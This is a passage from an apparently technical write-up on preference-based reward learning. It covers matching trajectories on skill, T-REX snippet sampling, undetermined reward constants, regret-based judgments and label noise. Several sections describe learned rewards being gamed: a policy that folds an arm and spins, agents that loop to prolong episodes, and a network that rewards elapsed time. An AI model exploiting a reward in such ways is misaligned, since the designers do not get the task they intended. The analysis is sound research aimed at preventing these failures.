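Neither approach gives a scale that works everywhere. *RHYVE* (Wu, Zheng and colleagues, 2026), which studies when to trust reward functions written by language models, explicitly avoids assuming one and chooses a measure for each task, such as success rate. Success rate would be useless here, because matching on it would also match the goal outcome. The paper also reports that comparisons between reward functions were unreliable when the policy was still weak, possibly because it had not yet reached the states where the rewards differ. A matched pair of runs that both end before the first coin would be useless for much the same reason.

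### Exact matching, calipers and combined scores

Statisticians have used matching since the first half of the twentieth century to compare people who received a treatment with similar people who did not. *Matching Methods for Causal Inference* (Stuart, 2010) reviews the methods. In a competence-matched comparison, a better goal outcome corresponds to the treatment, skill to background characteristics such as age, and the preference label to the result. Stuart's rule that matches should be chosen before looking at the results also applies here, because it prevents anyone from selecting the pairs that give a desired answer.

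Exact matching, the cleanest method, accepts only pairs with identical values, so it quickly runs out of pairs. Stuart cites a 1947 study with groups of 671 and 523 people, in which only 23 pairs matched exactly on six characteristics. A common compromise is to require only that both values fall in the same broad range, such as 250 to 300 steps.

A caliper accepts any pair whose difference is below a set limit. Paul Rosenbaum and Donald Rubin, who developed much of the theory in the 1980s, generally suggested a quarter of a standard deviation of a combined score. For survival in the five-trajectory example, that is about 25 steps, and the only strict pair that qualifies is trajectories 3 and 4. A caliper of 100 steps accepts five strict pairs, but in four of them the winner also survived longer, so most of the original problem returns. This is a particular danger in a learner's history, where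 small differences in skill nearly all favour the later and better run.

The direction of the remaining differences therefore matters as well as their size. Suppose the winner in each of two pairs has two more coins than the loser, but survived 20 more steps in one pair and 20 fewer in the other. If the labels follow the coins, the total penalty for the two pairs is lowest at w_s = 0, because a reward for survival improves one prediction and worsens the other by more. Such balanced pairs provide evidence about w_s that exactly matched pairs cannot. An experimenter can check the balance by averaging the winner's skill minus the loser's over all pairs and dividing by the standard deviation. Stuart gives 0.25 as the largest value at which further statistical adjustment is trustworthy, and advises against significance tests because they can seem to show better balance when the sample has only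 shrunk.

To match on several skills at once, the experimenter can combine them using the Mahalanobis distance, which accounts for their different units and the correlations between them. Suppose survival and coverage have a correlation of 0.8. If one run is one standard deviation ahead of another on both skills, the distance is 1.1. If it is one standard deviation ahead on survival but one behind on coverage, the distance is 10, because that combination is much rarer. According to Stuart, the method works well with fewer than eight variables, so three skills are within its range.

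Rosenbaum and Rubin's propensity score is the probability that someone receives the treatment given their characteristics. For trajectories, it would be the probability of a good goal outcome given the run's skills. The skill-only ranker from the previous section provides a similar score without any measure of the goal, and an experimenter could keep the pairs in which it gives each trajectory close to a 50% chance of being preferred. But that ranker is fitted to the preference labels, which breaks the rule about choosing matches before using the labels. Fitting the ranker on one set of trajectories and matching on another would reduce the problem.

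Differences in skills can also cancel out in any single score, so a run with long survival and poor control can have the same score as one with short survival and good control. Stuart notes that matching on the propensity score makes groups similar on average without making each pair similar. This matters more for learning rewards than for studying medical treatments, because the Bradley–Terry model compares the members of each pair directly. With only three skills, a separate caliper for each or the Mahalanobis distance seems the better choice.

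Che, Meng and Miratrix (2024) say in *Caliper Synthetic Matching* that standard matching often does worse than modelling the results directly or weighting the data, and they propose calipers that adapt to the data. They value matching mainly for its transparency, which is also a strong advantage here because anyone can watch two matched runs and see whether they look equally skilled.

### When survival is part of the goal

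Suppose the designer wants the agent to collect coins and also to stay alive, because the agent is an expensive robot. The correct w_s is then positive, but matching pairs on competence removes the evidence for it. If training also penalises large weights, w_s ends up at zero, and the agent will destroy itself to collect one more coin.

Ties make this worse if the experimenter assigns them automatically. Declaring trajectories 4 and 5 equal because both have five coins assumes that survival has no value of its own, which is the question being tested. The experimenter can avoid this by showing goal-matched pairs to a judge and recording the judge's preferences. If the judge calls a pair equal, that is evidence for w_s = 0, while a preference for the longer run is evidence that survival matters in itself.

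### When survival results from pursuing the goal

Even if survival has no value of its own, it can depend on progress toward the goal. Suppose every fifth coin brings an extra life, which adds about 100 steps. Trajectory 4, with five coins, would have lasted only about 200 steps without the extra life. It matches trajectory 3 on survival, but its player was less skilled.

Medical researchers treat this as a serious mistake. Stuart advises against matching on anything the treatment may have affected, and *COSMOS-E*, a guide to reviewing observational studies, notes that matching on a step between cause and effect can introduce bias. If a drug prevents heart attacks by lowering blood pressure, comparing only people with equal blood pressure after treatment hides the benefit.

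The objection is weaker for rewards when a judge supplies the labels. Medical researchers usually want to know a drug's whole effect, including the part that works through blood pressure. But a reward function only has to capture the value of coins in themselves, because the new agent can learn during training that coins also prolong the game. A judge who cares about coins will prefer trajectory 4 to trajectory 3 whatever the reason for trajectory 4's length, so w_g is still positive.

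With timestamps, the objection holds in full. The less skilled player behind trajectory 4 may well be an earlier checkpoint than the one behind trajectory 3. If so, the timestamps rank trajectory 3, with three coins, above trajectory 4, with five, and training on the matched pair lowers w_g. Matching has selected cases where the coins made up for a lack of skill.

Under either kind of label, matching may also discard most of the useful data. If coins reliably prolong a run, few runs with many coins can be paired with a run that has few coins but lasts equally long. The problem is worse when matching on coverage, because an agent that collects coins from all over a map has to visit all of it.

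A better measure of skill solves part of the problem. Measured by steps per life, trajectory 4 would score 150 and trajectory 3 would score 300, so they would no longer match. Testing skill in a level without coins would serve the same purpose. If neither is possible, Stuart recommends leaving the variable out of the matching and including it in the later analysis.

### When pursuing the goal is dangerous

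Coins may also lie next to traps, so that collecting them shortens the run. Suppose survival follows the rule

steps = 300 + 100·c − 20·g,

where c is a score for control and g is the number of coins. Two players with c = 1 collect five coins and one coin. The first lasts 300 steps and the second 380. If a judge prefers the run with five coins, neither skill can explain it, because control is equal and survival favours the loser.

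Matching the runs on survival creates a gap in control. A player needs c = 1.8 to last 380 steps with five coins. The new pair has equal survival, but the winner is 0.8 better on control, so a reward for precise movement fully explains the preference.

This is a known hazard of matching. Stuart notes that matching can widen the difference between groups on a few variables while narrowing it on most, and *Health status among greenhouse workers exposed to different levels of pesticides* points out that some combinations of variables can become less balanced even when the groups' averages move closer on every variable. The defence is to measure every skill after matching, including those not used for matching, and to match survival and control together if a gap has opened.

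Pairs in which the loser is more skilled are worth keeping because they are direct evidence that skill is not the goal. But if only such pairs were used, every winner would have the shorter run, and the fit could err in the opposite direction by pushing w_s below zero, which would reward dying early.

### Adjusting for skill or hiding it

An experimenter can also keep all the pairs and add a skill term to the model. The logit becomes ΔR + v·Δk, where R is the reward network's output, k is the skill measures and v is their fitted weights. After training, the experimenter discards the skill term and gives the new agent only R.

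A network can usually infer skill from its inputs. If R already contains w_s·s, the data determine only the sum of w_s and the matching entry in v, not how that sum is split between them. Penalising the network's weights more heavily than v shifts the weight on skill into the v term, which is discarded. But if survival is part of the goal, this also discards the value of survival.

Adjustment doesn't remove the need for overlap either. In the five-trajectory example, survival can still account for eight of the nine strict pairs, and the clear evidence for coins comes from trajectories 3 and 4. The other pairs can help only if the assumed formula for skill is right. Stuart reports that linear adjustment can increase bias when the true relationship is moderately curved and the groups are far apart. Stuart also gives the example of a population in which all heavy drug users are also heavy drinkers,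 so no adjustment can separate the effects of the two.

Another option is to hide skill from the reward network. *Causal Confusion and Reward Misidentification in Preference-Based Reward Learning* (Tien, He and colleagues, 2022) tested this on a simulated robot arm that had to reach a target. The true reward depended on the distance to the target and the size of the action, but the network also received the arm's joint angles and speeds. The learned reward predicted 96.6% of held-out preferences correctly, yet a policy trained on it reached the target only 10% of the time, compared with 82.7% for one trained on the true reward. The policy trained on the learned reward folded the arm and spun. Removing the irrelevant inputs greatly improved performance. This works when the experimenter has a list of inputs and knows which ones don't affect the true reward. On a game screen, the pixels that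 show the coins also show how well the player moves, so the experimenter can't hide skill by removing them without hiding the coins too.

In medical statistics, matching and adjustment work best together, and Stuart cites many studies that support this. In *A simulation study on matched case-control designs*, matching on a background factor greatly reduced the bias from it, and then adjusting for the same factor removed nearly all the rest. For trajectories, this would mean using a caliper tight enough to exclude large differences in skill, then fitting a skill term to adjust for the small ones. Nobody seems to have tested this combination on learned rewards.

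## Sampling snippets aligned in time

Two snippets can match on skill and still come from different points in a game. Late in a game of Breakout, most of the bricks are gone, so the screen looks different from the opening even if the player is no better. If the preferred snippet usually comes from later in its run, the reward network may learn to assign higher reward to late-game screens. T-REX's Atari training data has this feature by design.

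### The start-time rule

For every Atari game except Enduro, Brown and colleagues cut the two snippets of each training pair in a fixed order:

1. Cut a snippet from the worse trajectory, starting at a random step t_i.
2. Cut a snippet of the same length from the better trajectory, starting at a random step t_j that is no earlier than t_i.

An open-source implementation, *ding.reward_model.trex_reward_model*, also chooses t_i early enough for the snippet to fit inside the shorter trajectory, so that a valid t_j always exists.

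Brown and colleagues found that this rule worked better than choosing both starts freely. They suggested that it helps by excluding pairs that compare a late part of a worse run with an early part of a better one, where the label could easily be wrong, and by encouraging a reward that rises as the game progresses. DI-engine's *TREX* documentation page justifies the rule on the grounds that later states in a trajectory are usually better than earlier ones.

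A game screen often displays progress as a number, which would make the network's task too easy. Besides the score and the number of lives, Brown and colleagues masked the sector number and remaining enemies in Beam Rider, the oxygen meter and rescued divers in Seaquest, and the car's race position in Enduro. Some indicators remained visible, including Enduro's odometer, which only goes up. When they mapped which parts of the Enduro screen influenced the predicted reward, the odometer was among them.

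For Enduro, where short snippets had failed, the team used 2,000 pairs of full trajectories. For each pair, they removed up to five frames from the start of each trajectory and kept only every third, fourth, fifth or sixth frame. This random cropping and thinning produced many versions of the same few races, each still covering the whole race.

The simulated robots didn't need the start-time rule either, so their timestamp results don't depend on it. Their reward networks trained on 5,000 random pairs of 50-step snippets, cut from trajectories that were all 1,000 steps long.

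### How much later the preferred snippet starts

Suppose both trajectories have 1,000 possible starting steps, and every permitted start is equally likely. Then t_i averages 500. Since t_j falls between t_i and 1,000, it averages 750, so the preferred snippet starts 250 steps later on average. If the worse run ended sooner and has only 500 possible starts, t_i averages 250 and t_j averages 625, so the average gap grows to 375 steps.

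The table compares the rule with two alternatives. A negative gap means that the preferred snippet starts earlier.

| Starts in worse run | Starts in better run | Average gap, free choice | Average gap, T-REX rule | Gap, exact alignment |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 1,000 | 1,000 | 0 | 250 | 0 |
| 500 | 1,000 | 250 | 375 | 0 |
| 1,000 | 500 | −250 | 125 | 0 |

Choosing both starts freely removes the gap only when the runs are equally long. In a learner's history, the better run usually lasts longer, so the second row is the typical case. How long each run survives therefore affects the comparison, even though the snippets have equal length.

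The direction of the gap in start times matters more than its size. Under the T-REX rule, the preferred snippet never starts before the other one, so "prefer the later snippet" is correct for every pair except the few that start at the same step. A network that could infer elapsed time from its input could fit the training data almost perfectly without learning anything from the ranking. Its reward would need to rise only slightly with time. If the reward rises by 0.0001 per step, two 75-step snippets that start 250 steps apart have returns that differ by 75 × 250 × 0.0001, or about 1.9. The Bradley–Terry model then gives the later one an 87% chance of being preferred.

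The network's only input is four consecutive screens, with no clock, but many things on a screen change steadily during a game. Brown and colleagues searched their trajectories for the screens with the highest and lowest predicted rewards. In Breakout the lowest was a screen with no bricks destroyed, and in Space Invaders it was the start of the game. The highest in Space Invaders showed every alien destroyed, which never happened in the demonstrations. A good reward for Space Invaders would give these results, but so would a reward for elapsed time, because the number of aliens falls as the game goes on.

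To help separate the two explanations, an experimenter could run a control that keeps the start-time rule but shuffles the ranking before retraining the network. After shuffling, the "better" trajectory is no better on average than the other, so any consistent preference the network still learns must come from the rule.

### Starting both snippets at the same step

Exact alignment sets t_i = t_j, so the two snippets in each pair have the same elapsed time. Elapsed time therefore can't explain any preference, but the pairs also provide no evidence about whether it matters.

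The drawback is that snippets can only come from times that both runs reached. If the worse run lasts 300 steps and the better one 1,000, a 75-step snippet has to start by step 225, and the last 700 steps of the better run, where the learner got furthest, never appear in that comparison. The sampled pairs therefore come disproportionately from the opening, where runs tend to look alike and the label has little to do with what the snippets show.

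A caliper on starting times discards fewer pairs than exact matching. The experimenter could allow the starts to differ by up to 50 steps, with the preferred snippet starting earlier as often as it starts later. The average gap is still zero, and the small differences in both directions provide some evidence about whether elapsed time has any value. However, a caliper this narrow adds little data from late in the game.

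Even exact alignment doesn't put both players in the same situation. After 500 steps, a good Breakout player may have cleared half the wall while a poor one has barely touched it, so the preferred snippet still shows fewer bricks. This does little harm in Breakout because players score by clearing bricks. But in a game about collecting coins in a maze, the faster player may be several rooms further in at step 500, and a network could learn to reward distant rooms instead of coins.

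The alternative is to align snippets by their starting situation, for example by requiring the same room, the same number of lives and a similar number of coins left nearby. The starting situation can't result from anything that happens in the snippet, so matching on it avoids matching on a consequence of the outcome, as long as the label refers only to the snippet. If the label refers to the whole run, it also reflects the coins the player collected earlier, and matching on the situation removes some of that information.

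### A constant that equal-length snippets can't determine

Adding a constant c to every state's reward raises the return of any L-step snippet by c·L. This cancels when two such snippets are compared, so equal-length pairs cannot determine c, however many are sampled. This holds under the start-time rule, exact alignment and competence matching.

Changing the constant doesn't affect how well the reward function fits the snippets, but it can change what a new agent does. Suppose the reward is 1 per coin plus c per step, and the agent can choose between a 300-step run with five coins and a 1,000-step run with one coin. With c = 0, the returns are 5 and 1. With c = 0.01, they are 8 and 11, so the agent prefers the longer run. With c = −0.02, they are −1 and −19, and dying after ten steps with no coins is better than either, with a return of −0.2.

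The constant is harmless if every run has the same length, because it then adds the same amount to every policy's return. But many tasks end at success or failure, so run lengths can vary. *Models of human preference for learning reward functions* (Knox, Hatgis-Kessell and colleagues, 2022) gives the example of a grid in which each step has a reward of −1 until the agent reaches a goal. Changing that reward to +1 leaves every predicted preference unchanged, but the best policy is then to avoid the goal forever.

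Knox and colleagues taught people the rules of a delivery game on a 10 × 10 grid, then had them compare pairs of three-move segments. Reaching the destination gave a reward of 50, hitting a sheep gave −50 and ended the game, and ordinary moves gave −1 or −2. The standard method, which assumes that people prefer the segment with the larger sum of rewards, learned a reward function from 1,437 of these comparisons. The resulting policy did much worse than random moves, scoring −12.7 on a scale where random moves score 0 and the best policy scores 1.

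Knox and colleagues then added pairs in which one segment ended before the other, and fixed the reward at zero after the end of the game. If one segment has three moves and the other has two, the constant no longer cancels. With the enlarged dataset of 1,812 comparisons, the same method learned a near-optimal policy. When they removed only the early-ending segments, the score fell back to −12.7.

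They call this an imperfect fix, because people may not regard the time after the end as worth zero. A judge might think, for instance, that a van that has finished its delivery is free to start another. A learner's history adds a further difficulty, because the better run is usually the one still going when the other has ended. If the label comes from the ranking of whole runs, filling out the shorter run with zeros would produce many pairs in which the run that lasts longer wins, and the fitted constant would come out positive whether or not survival is part of the goal. For the early-ending pairs, a judge needs to compare the endings themselves.

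### What the sign of the reward does

Adversarial imitation learning demonstrates this clearly because researchers can change the sign of the reward without changing the expert data. A classifier estimates the probability D that a step came from an expert rather than the agent, and the agent receives more reward for steps that look like the expert's. In *Addressing reward bias in Adversarial Imitation Learning with neutral reward functions*, Jena, Agrawal and Sycara (2020) compared three reward formulas that all rise with D. The formula −log(1 − D) is always positive, log D is always negative, and their sum, log D − log(1 − D), which they call neutral, can be either.

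They tested the formulas in five small gridworlds. In Empty and DoorKey, an episode can end early only when the agent reaches the goal. In the other three, it can also end early when the agent fails by opening a door of the wrong colour, opening two doors in the wrong order, or stepping into lava. The constant rewards in the table fix D at 0.5, which gives the agent about +0.69 or −0.69 at every step and no information about the expert. The figures are success rates over three training runs with 20 trials each.

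| Reward | Empty | DoorKey | GoToDoor | RedBlueDoors | DistShift |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Positive, learned | 3% | 0% | 0% | 0% | 0% |
| Positive, constant | 0% | 0% | 0% | 0% | 0% |
| Negative, learned | 100% | 100% | 93% | 83% | 85% |
| Negative, constant | 100% | 25% | 38% | 0% | 65% |
| Neutral, learned | 100% | 100% | 97% | 91% | 97% |

With the positive reward, agents almost never finished the task, and their episodes ran until the time limit. Jena and colleagues explain why with an idealised classifier that gives a reward of 1 for an expert action and 0 for any other. An agent one step from the goal can finish and collect one more reward, or alternate between a useless action and an expert action and collect a reward every second step forever. Looping gives a higher discounted return than finishing whenever the discount factor is above about 0.62, and about 50 times the return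 at a typical value of 0.99.

The negative reward gives the agent an incentive to end the episode. In Empty, the only way to do that is to reach the goal, so a constant reward of −0.69 produced perfect success without any expert data. Success in Empty therefore does not show that the algorithm has learned the goal. In the games with a wrong way to finish, the constant reward did much worse, and the learned negative reward also did somewhat worse than the neutral one.

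Because of such results, the documentation of imitation, an open-source library of reward-learning algorithms, recommends testing only on tasks of fixed length. According to the documentation, an algorithm can solve two common test tasks, MountainCar and CartPole, by learning only the sign of the reward. A negative reward works in MountainCar because an episode ends when the car reaches the top of the hill, and a positive reward works in CartPole because an episode ends when the pole falls. By default, the library raises an error if someone trains its main reward-learning algorithms on tasks of variable length.

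The neutral formula works because it has a natural zero at D = 0.5, where the classifier rates the agent and the expert as equally likely. T-REX's network has no such reference point. To reduce problems with the scale of its rewards in the Atari games, Brown and colleagues passed the network's output x through a sigmoid, 1/(1 + exp(−x)), before giving it to the new agent. The sigmoid's values lie between 0 and 1, so every step earns a positive reward. If the network outputs −4 for a dull state, the agent still receives 0.018, and 1,000 such steps earn about as much as 18 steps with rewards close to 1.

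The undetermined constant also still affects the rewards after the sigmoid. Suppose two states have outputs of −4 and −3. After the sigmoid, the second state's reward is 2.6 times the first's. Adding 8 to every output changes no predicted preference between equal-length snippets, but the outputs become 4 and 5, and the second state's reward is only 1% larger. The agent then earns almost the same reward whatever it does, as long as it stays alive.

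A positive reward at every step suits many Atari games, because they end when the player fails. This may explain some of T-REX's success, since surviving is enough for a high score in Breakout. In Pong, winning also ends the game, so the sigmoid gives the agent a reason to prolong it, in addition to the preference for long games that the network had already learned.

### What a snippet's label means

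T-REX labels each pair of snippets by the ranking of the full trajectories they come from, which Brown and colleagues describe as weak supervision. For example, suppose the better run collects five coins in 1,000 steps and the worse run collects three, all at random times. If we draw a 75-step snippet from each run, the two contain the same number of coins in about 60% of pairs, usually none. The preferred snippet, which comes from the better run, has more coins in 26% of pairs and fewer in 14%.

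Ties cause more trouble than wrong labels, because the right labels outnumber the wrong ones. Coins can't explain the label in a tied pair, but the snippet from the better run may still show steadier movement or a later stage of the game, and the network can lower its loss by rewarding those. Inheriting the label therefore turns most tied pairs into goal-matched pairs in which the more skilled snippet wins, when they should be labeled as ties. Matching the snippets on skill removes skill as an explanation for the label, but it doesn't make the tied pairs informative about coins.

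Longer snippets contain more of the outcome that the label refers to, but they also make it harder to work out which moments were responsible for it. In simulations by Knox and colleagues, the standard method usually learned better rewards as segments grew from 1 step to 20, but each label in those simulations was based on the segment's own rewards.

If people label the snippets directly, the label no longer depends on what happened elsewhere in the run. But it may not measure the sum of rewards in the snippet, which Knox and colleagues call its partial return. They propose that people judge a segment by its regret, meaning how much the agent's decisions cost it compared with the best possible play. When actions have predictable results, this is

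regret = V(start) − (partial return + V(end)),

where V is the largest total reward that an agent could still earn from a given state. Perfect play has a regret of zero, however little there was to earn. One of their illustrations is a car speeding towards a brick wall. It hasn't lost any reward yet, but its regret is high because a crash is now unavoidable. Another car scrapes the wall while escaping a crash, and so has a lower partial return but no regret.

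In the delivery game, regret predicted people's choices better than partial return did. The average penalty per comparison was 0.57 for regret, 0.62 for partial return and 0.69 for guessing. A model that could weight the parts of the regret formula separately did better, at 0.55. It gave the value of the final position almost as much weight as the rewards in the segment, and the value of the starting position about half as much. So these participants seem to have cared about where a segment led, but only partly allowed for where it began. They had learned the game's rules beforehand, and people who understand a task less well may be worse at recognising good decisions.

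The standard partial-return model and the regret model can disagree about pairs that match on time and skill but start in different situations. Suppose player A starts near five coins and collects four, losing the chance to collect the fifth. Player B starts near one coin and collects it. The snippets are otherwise identical. With 1 point per coin, the partial returns are 4 and 1, so the partial-return model gives A a 95% chance of being preferred. The regrets are 1 and 0, so the regret model gives B a 73% chance. If the judge picks B and the algorithm assumes partial return, the pair lowers the estimated value of a coin.

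Aligning snippets by situation largely prevents this, because V(start) is then equal for both players and cancels. The value of the final position can still differ, so the experimenter should also tell judges whether to count it. Knox and colleagues suspect that instructions and interface design can influence which of the two readings people use. The problem doesn't arise for complete runs that begin in the same state, if actions have predictable results. Nothing remains to be earned at the end, so partial return and regret rank the runs in the same order.

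### Using time as a measure of progress

Some methods use elapsed time as the learning signal. *Rank2Reward* (Yang, Tjia et al., 2024) takes two frames from the same expert video and uses the Bradley–Terry model to give the later frame a higher value. The same expert produced both frames, so their order doesn't reflect a difference in skill. In this respect, comparing them is closer to a competence-matched comparison than comparing runs from different stages of training.

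The method assumes that the demonstrations are optimal and that an expert always moves closer to the goal. It can also fail in states that the expert never visited. In a simple maze, the ranking gave high values to places outside the demonstrations, and moving towards higher values didn't necessarily lead to the goal. Yang and colleagues therefore add a classifier, as in adversarial imitation, that lowers the reward for states unlike the expert's. In a real-robot sweeping task, the combined method left none of the objects on the table, while an adversarial method without the ranking left 60%. *PROGRESSOR* (2025) similarly lowers its estimates of progress for unfamiliar observations while the agent trains.

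*TimeRewarder* (Liu, Wen and colleagues, 2026) trains a model to predict how far apart two frames are in time, instead of only which comes later. For frames u and v of a video with T frames, the target is (v − u)/(T − 1). In a 101-frame video, the target is 0.3 from frame 20 to frame 50 and −0.3 from frame 50 to frame 20. The new agent's reward at each step is the predicted distance from its previous frame to its current one. If the predictions are accurate, the agent loses what it gained when it moves back, and it earns nothing by standing still, even in an advanced state. It could collect reward by waiting there if each state had its own positive reward. The reversed pairs also fix the constant that T-REX leaves undetermined, because they make zero mean "no progress".

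Liu and colleagues tested TimeRewarder on ten simulated robot-arm tasks, using 100 expert videos per task and an additional signal when the robot succeeded. TimeRewarder had the highest final success rate on nine tasks, and it also beat the tasks' hand-written rewards on nine. When they left out the reversed pairs, performance dropped sharply on two tasks in which the robot often failed to grasp an object, apparently because the model scored failed grasps as partial success.

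Elapsed time is a poor measure of progress when a task involves returning to an earlier position. Liu and colleagues describe a robot whose hand looks the same when it reaches for a drawer, four steps before the end, and when it withdraws, one step before the end. A model that sees one frame at a time predicts the average, 2.5 steps before the end. They suggest giving the model several past frames so it can tell the two moments apart. A game in which the player circles the same track collecting coins would cause the same problem on every lap.

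Most of a learner's history also violates the assumption that later frames are closer to the goal. If an early checkpoint drives steadily towards a wall and crashes, the last frames before the crash would be treated as the closest to the goal. The learner's late, successful runs are more like expert videos, and if they all come from one checkpoint, improvement during training can't explain the order of their frames.

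## Finding matched pairs in one learner's history

The easiest place to look for competence-matched pairs is a learner's existing history. Among hundreds of past runs, some may happen to show equal skill but different results. However, this search tends to find few useful pairs, and timestamps don't reliably indicate which run in a pair is better.

### The search

1. Measure survival, coverage and control for every run, and note which checkpoint produced it.
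2. Set a caliper for each skill before looking at any preference labels.
3. List every pair of runs that falls inside all the calipers.
4. Keep the pairs whose goal outcomes differ.
5. Report how many pairs remain, how many different runs they involve, and which part of training they come from.

The experimenter can carry out the fourth step without already knowing the goal, using a list of candidates such as coins collected, enemies destroyed, and rooms reached. They keep any pair that differs clearly on at least one candidate and use the labels to determine which one matters.

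The report should include the number of different runs, because one unusual run can appear in dozens of pairs. Three hundred pairs built from thirty runs contain much less evidence than three hundred built from two hundred runs. The report should also include which part of training the pairs come from. If every surviving pair comes from the first hour, the reward is learned only from comparisons between beginner-level runs.

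### How many pairs survive

The Beam Rider checkpoints A to D, from the Bayesian REX experiments, show how scarce matches can be. Brown and colleagues saved these four checkpoints after 25, 325, 800 and 1,450 training updates, which gives six pairs. Each percentage below is the difference between a pair's two averages, relative to the lower one.

| Pair | Difference in length | Difference in score |
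|---|---|---|
| A and B | 2.9% | 46% |
| C and D | 24% | 41% |
| B and C | 69% | 160% |
| A and C | 74% | 280% |
| B and D | 110% | 268% |
| A and D | 116% | 438% |

With a 5% caliper on length, only the pair A and B remains. A 25% caliper adds C and D, but D lasts 24% longer than C, so a reward for survival could also explain that pair.

Even A and B match only on survival. B also scores more per step, possibly because it aims better, and aiming is a form of control. Both come from the first quarter of the period that the four checkpoints cover, when the learner was scoring less than a third of what it later did. The size of the gap is also uncertain. When Brown and colleagues evaluated the same checkpoints again for another test, A averaged 454.4 and B 774.8, a difference of 71% instead of 46%.

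The same count for the other four games in those experiments gives a mixed picture.

| Game | Pairs within 5% on length | Higher score divided by lower |
|---|---|---|
| Beam Rider | 1 of 6 | 1.46 |
| Breakout | 0 of 6 | – |
| Enduro | 3 of 6 | 3.6, 5.6 and 19.9 |
| Seaquest | 3 of 6 | 1.02, 1.05 and 1.07 |
| Space Invaders | 1 of 6 | 1.04 |

Eight of the 30 pairs match on length, but only four of those have scores more than 10% apart, and three of the four are from Enduro. In Enduro, even the no-op policy lasts as long as checkpoints A and B, so equal length is almost no evidence of equal driving skill. An experimenter would have to match Enduro pairs on something like collisions instead.

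Checkpoints C and D in Space Invaders are the only pair of the 30 in which the higher-scoring checkpoint has shorter runs. Such a pair is evidence against a reward for survival, but D's score is only 4% higher.

### Why overlap is rare

These counts use averages, and individual runs vary, so a search over single runs would find more matches. How many more depends on the spread, which Brown and colleagues don't report. Suppose run lengths at each checkpoint follow a normal distribution with a standard deviation of 400 steps, and the caliper is 70 steps, about 5% of A's average. With 100 runs from each checkpoint, about 980 of the 10,000 possible pairs between A and B would match, compared with about 19 of the 10,000 between A and D.

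Those 19 pairs would also be atypical, because each matches an unusually long run by A with an unusually short run by D. They would pair A's luckiest games with D's unluckiest. The two checkpoints lack overlap because their ranges of skill meet only at the extremes.

Saving checkpoints more often produces more close matches, but the matched policies are then nearly identical. Between A and B, the average score rose by about 0.74 points per update. At that rate, checkpoints 50 updates apart, the spacing Brown and colleagues used for most of the T-REX Atari demonstrations, would differ by about 37 points, while checkpoints five updates apart would differ by fewer than four. Pairs this close pass any reasonable caliper on skill but fail the fourth step of the search, because their goal outcomes hardly differ.

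Waiting longer between checkpoints doesn't help if the learner has stopped improving. In Seaquest, B and D are 1,125 updates apart, yet their lengths differ by only 2.3% and their scores by 7%. A stretch of a history is useful if the learner started getting more of something without playing any better, perhaps because it discovered a new source of points. Many histories may contain few such stretches or none.

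This makes the caliper's width hard to choose. A tight caliper leaves only near-duplicates and a few lucky or unlucky runs, but loosening it brings back pairs whose winner is also more skilled. One sensible approach is to widen the caliper in small steps and stop as soon as the winners are more skilled on average than the losers. With the Beam Rider averages, the experimenter would have to stop at one pair.

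### Timestamps on matched pairs

Each pair then needs a label. The learner's history provides one without extra annotation, because the later run is better. Two runs from the same checkpoint can't be ordered this way, since they used the same policy and any difference in their results is due to chance.

Runs from different checkpoints do have an order, but it becomes less reliable as the checkpoints become more alike. Suppose the goal outcome of a single run has a standard deviation of s, and the later checkpoint's average is higher by d. If outcomes follow a normal distribution, the later run has the better outcome with probability

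Φ(d / (s·√2)),

where Φ is the cumulative normal distribution. With s = 10 and d = 10, the later run wins 76% of the time. With d = 2, it wins 56% of the time, which is close to a coin toss.

A label that is right 56% of the time contains some information, but extracting it takes a lot of data. About 15 independent pairs are enough to put a 76% success rate two standard errors above chance, but a 56% rate requires about 320. A history with one or two matched pairs per game won't contain that many.

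T-REX can tolerate some wrong labels. Brown and colleagues tested this on the simulated Hopper robot by sorting the stage 1 demonstrations correctly and then swapping random neighbours. Over nine runs at each noise level, performance held up reasonably well until about 15% of the pairs were in the wrong order, which is about five of the 36 pairs that nine demonstrations make. For timestamps to be 85% accurate in the example above, the two checkpoints' averages would have to differ by about 15, or one and a half standard deviations. Checkpoints that far apart on the goal will seldom match on skill.

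The comparison may make timestamps look better than they are, because swapping neighbours mostly creates errors between demonstrations of similar quality. *Ordinal Credit Assignment* (2026), which trains agents directly from comparisons, shows that the type of error can matter a lot. In LunarLander, a simulated landing task, one version of the method scored 262 with clean labels. Flipping about 25% of the labels at random reduced the score to 70, but flipping the same proportion only among near-ties gave 258. (A second version, which also learned to predict future reward, was unaffected by either kind of error.) Timestamp errors on matched pairs aren't confined to near-ties. With s = 10 and d = 2, the earlier run's average margin when it wins is about 11.

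This problem is much less noticeable in ordinary T-REX training, because most pairs drawn from a whole history come from checkpoints far apart. Timestamps usually rank those pairs correctly, so reliable labels outnumber unreliable ones. Matching removes those pairs and keeps the ones whose labels are less reliable.

Averaging reduces the noise. If each checkpoint has 100 recorded runs, the experimenter can treat the two groups as a single comparison and apply the Bradley–Terry model to their average predicted returns. With s = 10 and d = 2, the later group has the better average 92% of the time. Averaging wasn't possible with the T-REX demonstrations because they contained only one run per checkpoint.

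### Scores and human judges

A score avoids the problem because it records what happened in the run, whether or not luck was involved. A courier who delivers nine parcels because every light was green has still delivered nine parcels. With a score, then, even runs from the same checkpoint are useful. One hundred of them make 4,950 pairs with identical policies, but the experimenter still has to match the runs on survival and the other skills, because a lucky run may also be longer.

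Scores are useful for testing the method, and they can help when they arrive only at the end of a run but the new agent needs a reward at every step. Otherwise, someone with a reliable score has little need to infer the goal.

Human judges can also compare results directly, but they make mistakes. The online workers who ranked the T-REX Atari demonstrations saw two videos and a short description of the game's goal. Brown and colleagues collected six labels per pair and dropped pairs where the vote was tied or the winning answer was "Not Sure". In Beam Rider this left 54 of 66 pairs, of which 63.0% were labeled correctly. The resulting agent scored 3,457.2, slightly more than the 3,335.7 achieved with the true ranking. In Enduro, where the labels were least accurate (58.6%), the agent scored 0.03. The 4.4-point difference in accuracy is unlikely to explain such different results on its own,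 so the tolerance found on Hopper isn't a threshold for every task.

Other datasets show similar or worse error rates. *Similarity as Reward Alignment* (2025) puts realistic disagreement between human labellers at around 25%, and cites earlier findings that a 10% error rate can do significant damage. *From Reward-Free Representations to Preferences* (2026) reports that human labels for a simulated robot hand handling a pen contradicted the true reward on 60% of pairs in one dataset and 55% in another, which is worse than the 50% expected from random labels.

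Matched pairs are probably harder to judge than most. *Evaluating Feature Dependent Noise in Preference-based Reinforcement Learning* (2026) points out that people are prone to error when two trajectories are similar, and that non-experts may not notice the similarity. But matching also helps, because a judge who is easily impressed by smooth play is less likely to be misled by it when both trajectories are equally smooth.

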